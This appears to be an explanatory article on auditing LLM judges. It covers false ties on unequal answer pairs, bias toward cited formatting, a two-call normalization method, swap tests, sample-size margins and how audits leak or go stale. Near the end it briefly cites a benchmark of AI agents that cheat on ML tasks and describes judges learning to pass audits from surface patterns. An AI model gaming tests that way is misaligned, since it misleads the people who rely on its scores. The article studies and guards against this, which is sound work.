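The table shows how often each judge called a tie. The researchers didn't run the two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on the soft-gap pairs.

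| Judge | Pairs | Plain | Warning | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Soft gap | 32.2% | 78.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Moderate gap | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Soft gap | 51.5% | 80.5% | 93.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Moderate gap | 0.0% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Soft gap | 70.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
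| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Moderate gap | 0.5% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Moderate gap | 0.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Moderate gap | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 57.0% | 48.0% |

Ties on soft-gap pairs are mostly correct, since people called ties there too. Ties on moderate-gap pairs are mostly false. Under the strict prompt, these false ties come from the instruction to disregard missing steps. Zhao and colleagues describe that prompt as a stress test and don't recommend it. The correctness-first results are more worrying because that prompt explicitly lets a missing step decide the comparison, yet Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma still declared ties on 21–57% of calls.

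The judges' ties mostly fell on pairs where people had not called a tie. People called ties on nine of the moderate-gap pairs, so a tie rate of about 9% would be right only if the judge's ties fell on those same pairs. Under the correctness-first prompt, Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 pairs, and the published precision of 0.119 means that people had called a tie on only five of them. DeepSeek did so on 33 pairs, and people had also called a tie on only five of those.

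Claude's tie rate of 28.5% is 57 tie verdicts in 200 calls. Those verdicts fell on 42 pairs, so 15 pairs were stable ties and 27 were half ties. The same calculation gives DeepSeek 9 stable ties and 24 half ties. A swap test would therefore reveal a problem on most of these pairs, but not on the stable ties, where the judge missed the difference in both orders.

The mildest instruction, the warning, seems to have produced most of the benefit. Under the plain prompt, the cited answer in soft-gap pairs won 50.5% of the time with GPT-5.5, 24.5% with DeepSeek and 10% with Claude. The warning cut all three rates to zero, and with it no judge called ties on more than 3% of moderate-gap comparisons. The stricter prompts couldn't lower the soft-gap rates further, and they had little to correct on the moderate-gap pairs, where the cited answer almost never won even under the plain prompt. They may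 still be useful on equal pairs. The strict instruction produced ties on all the equal HotpotQA pairs, but the published tables don't show how the warning alone performed there.

A test that uses only right and wrong answers would miss this loss. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy on the correctness conflicts stayed at 93% or above. However, the published table behind that figure gives results for a two-call method (97.7% for GPT-5.5, 98.0% for Claude and 93.0% for DeepSeek), not for the strict single prompt.

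The loss also depends on the task. Under the correctness-first prompt, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time on the FinQA pairs and 71.5% on HotpotQA, while DeepSeek chose it 46% of the time on FinQA and 79% on HotpotQA. Small wording changes mattered less. Three faithful paraphrases of the two middle prompts left Claude's FinQA results within three points of the originals, but a version that required a tie whenever the conclusions matched produced a tie on every pair.

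### Removing the formatting before judging

The two-call method hides source labels and formatting from the judge instead of asking the judge to ignore them. In the first call, a model leaves these out and converts both answers into records with fixed fields: the conclusion, the supporting facts, the reasoning that links them, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. In the second call, the judge compares the records without seeing the original answers.

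With this method, the five judges chose the plain answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate-gap comparisons from HotpotQA and never chose the cited one. The method also prevented formatting from distorting a small ranking. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 scored a system with complete, plain answers at 66.6% and a system with the cited version of the same answers at 98.2%. With two calls, the two systems scored 83.0% and 83.2%.

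The method uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. At GPT-5.5's prices, it cost $18.60–21.60 per 1,000 comparisons, which implies that judging with a single call costs about $3.60 per 1,000.

There are reasons to be careful with the recovery figures. The record has a field for missing support, so the first call may already have done much of the judging, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Claude got a perfect score by choosing the plain answer on all 100 pairs, including the nine that both people had called a tie, so a perfect score doesn't mean full agreement with them. DeepSeek became slightly worse at recognizing equal answers with the two-call method. When it compared the complete plain answers with their cited versions, it named a winner in 28 of 400 comparisons, up from 5 under the plain prompt.

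The moderate-gap pairs also have a design weakness. The better answer never has citations, so a judge that always chose the answer without citations would get a perfect score. Putting the citations in the better answer in half the pairs, as the reversed correctness conflicts do, would reveal this bias.

### Designing an audit

The TraceJudgeBench results suggest an audit with three kinds of pairs. Equal pairs show whether the judge picks false winners, pairs with a moderate quality gap show whether it calls false ties, and pairs with a clear gap show whether it can tell better answers from worse ones at all. The answers in each equal pair should differ in some harmless way, because many judges recognize exact copies. The audit should present every pair in both orders, since a judge may call a tie in only one of them. It should also use the same prompt, verdict format and sampling settings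 as in real use.

Researchers should also repeat each call, perhaps three times in each order, to see how many of the verdict changes after a swap are only noise. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompt wording, similarly compares the effect of rewording with each judge's agreement with itself. The repeats have to be new calls, because a saved response would make any judge look perfectly stable.

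Three repeats are enough to estimate noise across the whole set but not to settle a difficult pair. On the unstable questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 15 calls to match the 50-call result 90% of the time. Repeats also don't correct bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate" after finding judges that gave consistent but wrong scores.

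An audit should record whether the judge picked a winner and, if so, which answer it picked. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a comparison a tie but judges didn't, the judges chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. An even split would have suggested noise, but a split as uneven as the Spanish one suggests that the judges favored length or something correlated with it.

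Existing procedures only partly check whether a judge's ties are correct. *Reliability without Validity* proposes a five-step check to run before using a judge. The steps include swapping the answers, repeating the test at least three times, correcting for chance agreement and testing on at least two benchmarks. The check doesn't require pairs of equally good answers, and its standard accuracy measure leaves out pairs that people called ties. A judge that consistently picks the same winner between two equally good answers could therefore pass.

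Scores based only on consistency have the opposite problem, because they can reward incorrect ties. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in model answers, presents each pair of answers in both orders. It counts a tie in only one order as an error and a tie in both orders as a success. Feng and colleagues score swaps the same way, so a judge that always called a tie would get a perfect score on both.

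### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose two judges each take a swap test on 100 equal pairs, 100 moderate-gap pairs and 100 clear pairs. Judge T declares nearly every pair a tie, and Judge W never declares a tie. The table leaves out repeated calls for simplicity.

| Swap-test result | T, equal | T, moderate | T, clear | W, equal | W, moderate | W, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins twice | n/a | 6 | 24 | n/a | 50 | 76 |
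| Other consistent winner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 14 | 4 |
| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 36 | 20 |
| Half tie | 4 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable tie | 96 | 84 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judges T and W both get 126 of 300 pairs right, an accuracy of 42%, but they make different errors. T gets 96 equal, 6 moderate-gap and 24 clear pairs right, while W gets no equal pairs, 50 moderate-gap pairs and 76 clear ones. T has false ties on 84% of moderate-gap pairs and 60% of clear ones. W has false winners on 56% of equal pairs and reverses on a third of all pairs.

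Other single figures can make T look better. Its swap error is 10%, compared with 33% for W. On pairs with a real gap where the judge picked a consistent winner, T was right 30 times out of 30 and W 126 times out of 144. T does well on both measures because it avoids most of the comparisons.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs. If 10% were equal and the rest were split between the other two kinds, T would score 23% and W 57%. If 80% were equal, T would score 80% and W 13%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging a judge's accuracy over the classes so that the mix doesn't affect the score. In one of their examples, one judge finds 76% of safety violations and another finds 57%, but the second has higher ordinary accuracy because violations are rare.

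They wrote about judges that grade one answer at a time, and considered pairwise labels already balanced. That is reasonable for A and B but not for ties, which can be rare or common. Averaging over the three kinds of pairs would keep the result from depending on how common each kind is, but T and W would still both get 42%.

Counting reversals as ties would hide W's behavior further. W never called a tie, but it would appear to recognize 44% of equal pairs, and its accuracy would rise to 57%. The rule would also add false ties on 36 moderate-gap pairs and 20 clear pairs. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, the same rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar's clear pairs from 73.4% to 62.3%.

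The moderate-gap and clear results should also stay separate. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that made more of their mistakes on pairs with a large gap produced less accurate rankings.

### How many pairs are enough

For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

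$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A rate of 50% measured on 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The margin is 10 points with 100 pairs and 14 with 50, so DeepSeek's 46% on the FinQA pairs is a rough estimate. Halving the 7-point margin would take 800 pairs.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, so Zhao and colleagues use the Wilson interval there instead. If a judge has no false ties on 100 pairs, the Wilson interval for its false-tie rate still runs from 0% to 3.7%.

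Repeated calls and swapped orders don't count as additional pairs. An audit with 300 pairs, two orders and three repeats has 1,800 verdicts, but only 100 independent pairs of each kind. Those verdicts would cost less than $7 at the single-call price implied by the TraceJudgeBench figures. The human labels would cost much more, since each annotator for TraceJudgeBench spent about eight hours on 400 pairs.

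### Who decides that two answers are equal

A judge's own comparisons can't show whether it prefers an answer for its quality or for some other feature, so someone else has to decide which answers are equal. For TraceJudgeBench's equal pairs, the researchers decided that added source labels have no value. That is reasonable if the task is to judge conclusions, but a reader who wants to check the sources could fairly prefer the cited answer. Zhao and colleagues accept that citations can be part of quality when traceability matters.

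Adding filler to an answer may make it worse. The filler pairs in TraceJudgeBench had the same substance, but all three judges usually marked down the padded answer, and many readers would too. An audit that treated these pairs as ties would count the judges' preference as an error.

Some test sets have labels that nobody has checked. Soumik's "expected tie" pairs included 50 in which Gemini and Claude had answered the same question independently, so one answer could easily have been better. People checked only 30 of the formatting pairs. Soumik was one of the two annotators, and a third was excluded for choosing "Response 1" every time. The order of the answers needs to be randomized for human annotators just as it does for automated judges.

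Labels set by another model can favor judges that resemble that model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences, criticizes the original RewardBench because GPT-4 determined some of its correct choices, which favored reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

It would be better for several people outside the team that built the judge to label the pairs, using the same criteria the judge receives. Pairs they disagree on should form a separate group, since neither a tie nor a winner is clearly right. Even a small set of trusted labels can help with some decisions. Xu and colleagues used such a set to decide whether to correct a judge for its apparent preference for elaboration. With at least ten labeled answers, their check approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 simulated decisions, though they say the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

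### When an audit goes stale

A judge can learn to pass an audit without learning to recognize equal answers. TraceJudgeBench partly builds its pairs from templates and warns that a judge might detect the altered answer from surface patterns. A judge trained on the equal pairs could learn to call a tie whenever one answer is a copy of the other with a block of sources added at the end. It would do well on new pairs from the same template but might still choose the longer of two equally good essays.

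*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, describes several ways a test can leak. Training and test examples may share a source, or be near duplicates that a search for identical text misses. Developers can also leak a test without training on it, by querying it repeatedly and keeping whatever scores best. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 200 pairs, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 57% by luck. Prompts tested on the same pairs tend to share errors, so the real inflation would be smaller.

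High scores on a familiar test can fall after superficial changes to it. *reWordBench* (2025) altered RewardBench questions in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Changing only the format of the math answers could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. An audit could similarly replace source labels with another harmless difference, such as headings or a polite introduction, and check whether the ties remain.

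The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists common defenses against leakage, including keeping the labels private, encrypting the test, adding canary strings (distinctive text that helps developers find and remove a test from training data) and replacing the questions regularly. TraceJudgeBench's pairs, prompts and raw verdicts are public, which lets others check the work but makes leakage more likely. A developer could use the public pairs to improve a judge and keep a private set, with different questions and a different harmless feature, for the final test.

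An audit can go out of date even if the judge never sees it, because the answers the judge has to compare change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studied judges that compare versions of coding agents. It measured each judge's errors on old versions and used them to correct that judge's verdicts on new ones. The correction made the comparison less accurate in 59 of 60 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 was affected less than the other judges, but its average error still rose from 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points. A new generation of models is therefore a reason to collect new pairs, even when the judge and its prompt haven't changed.
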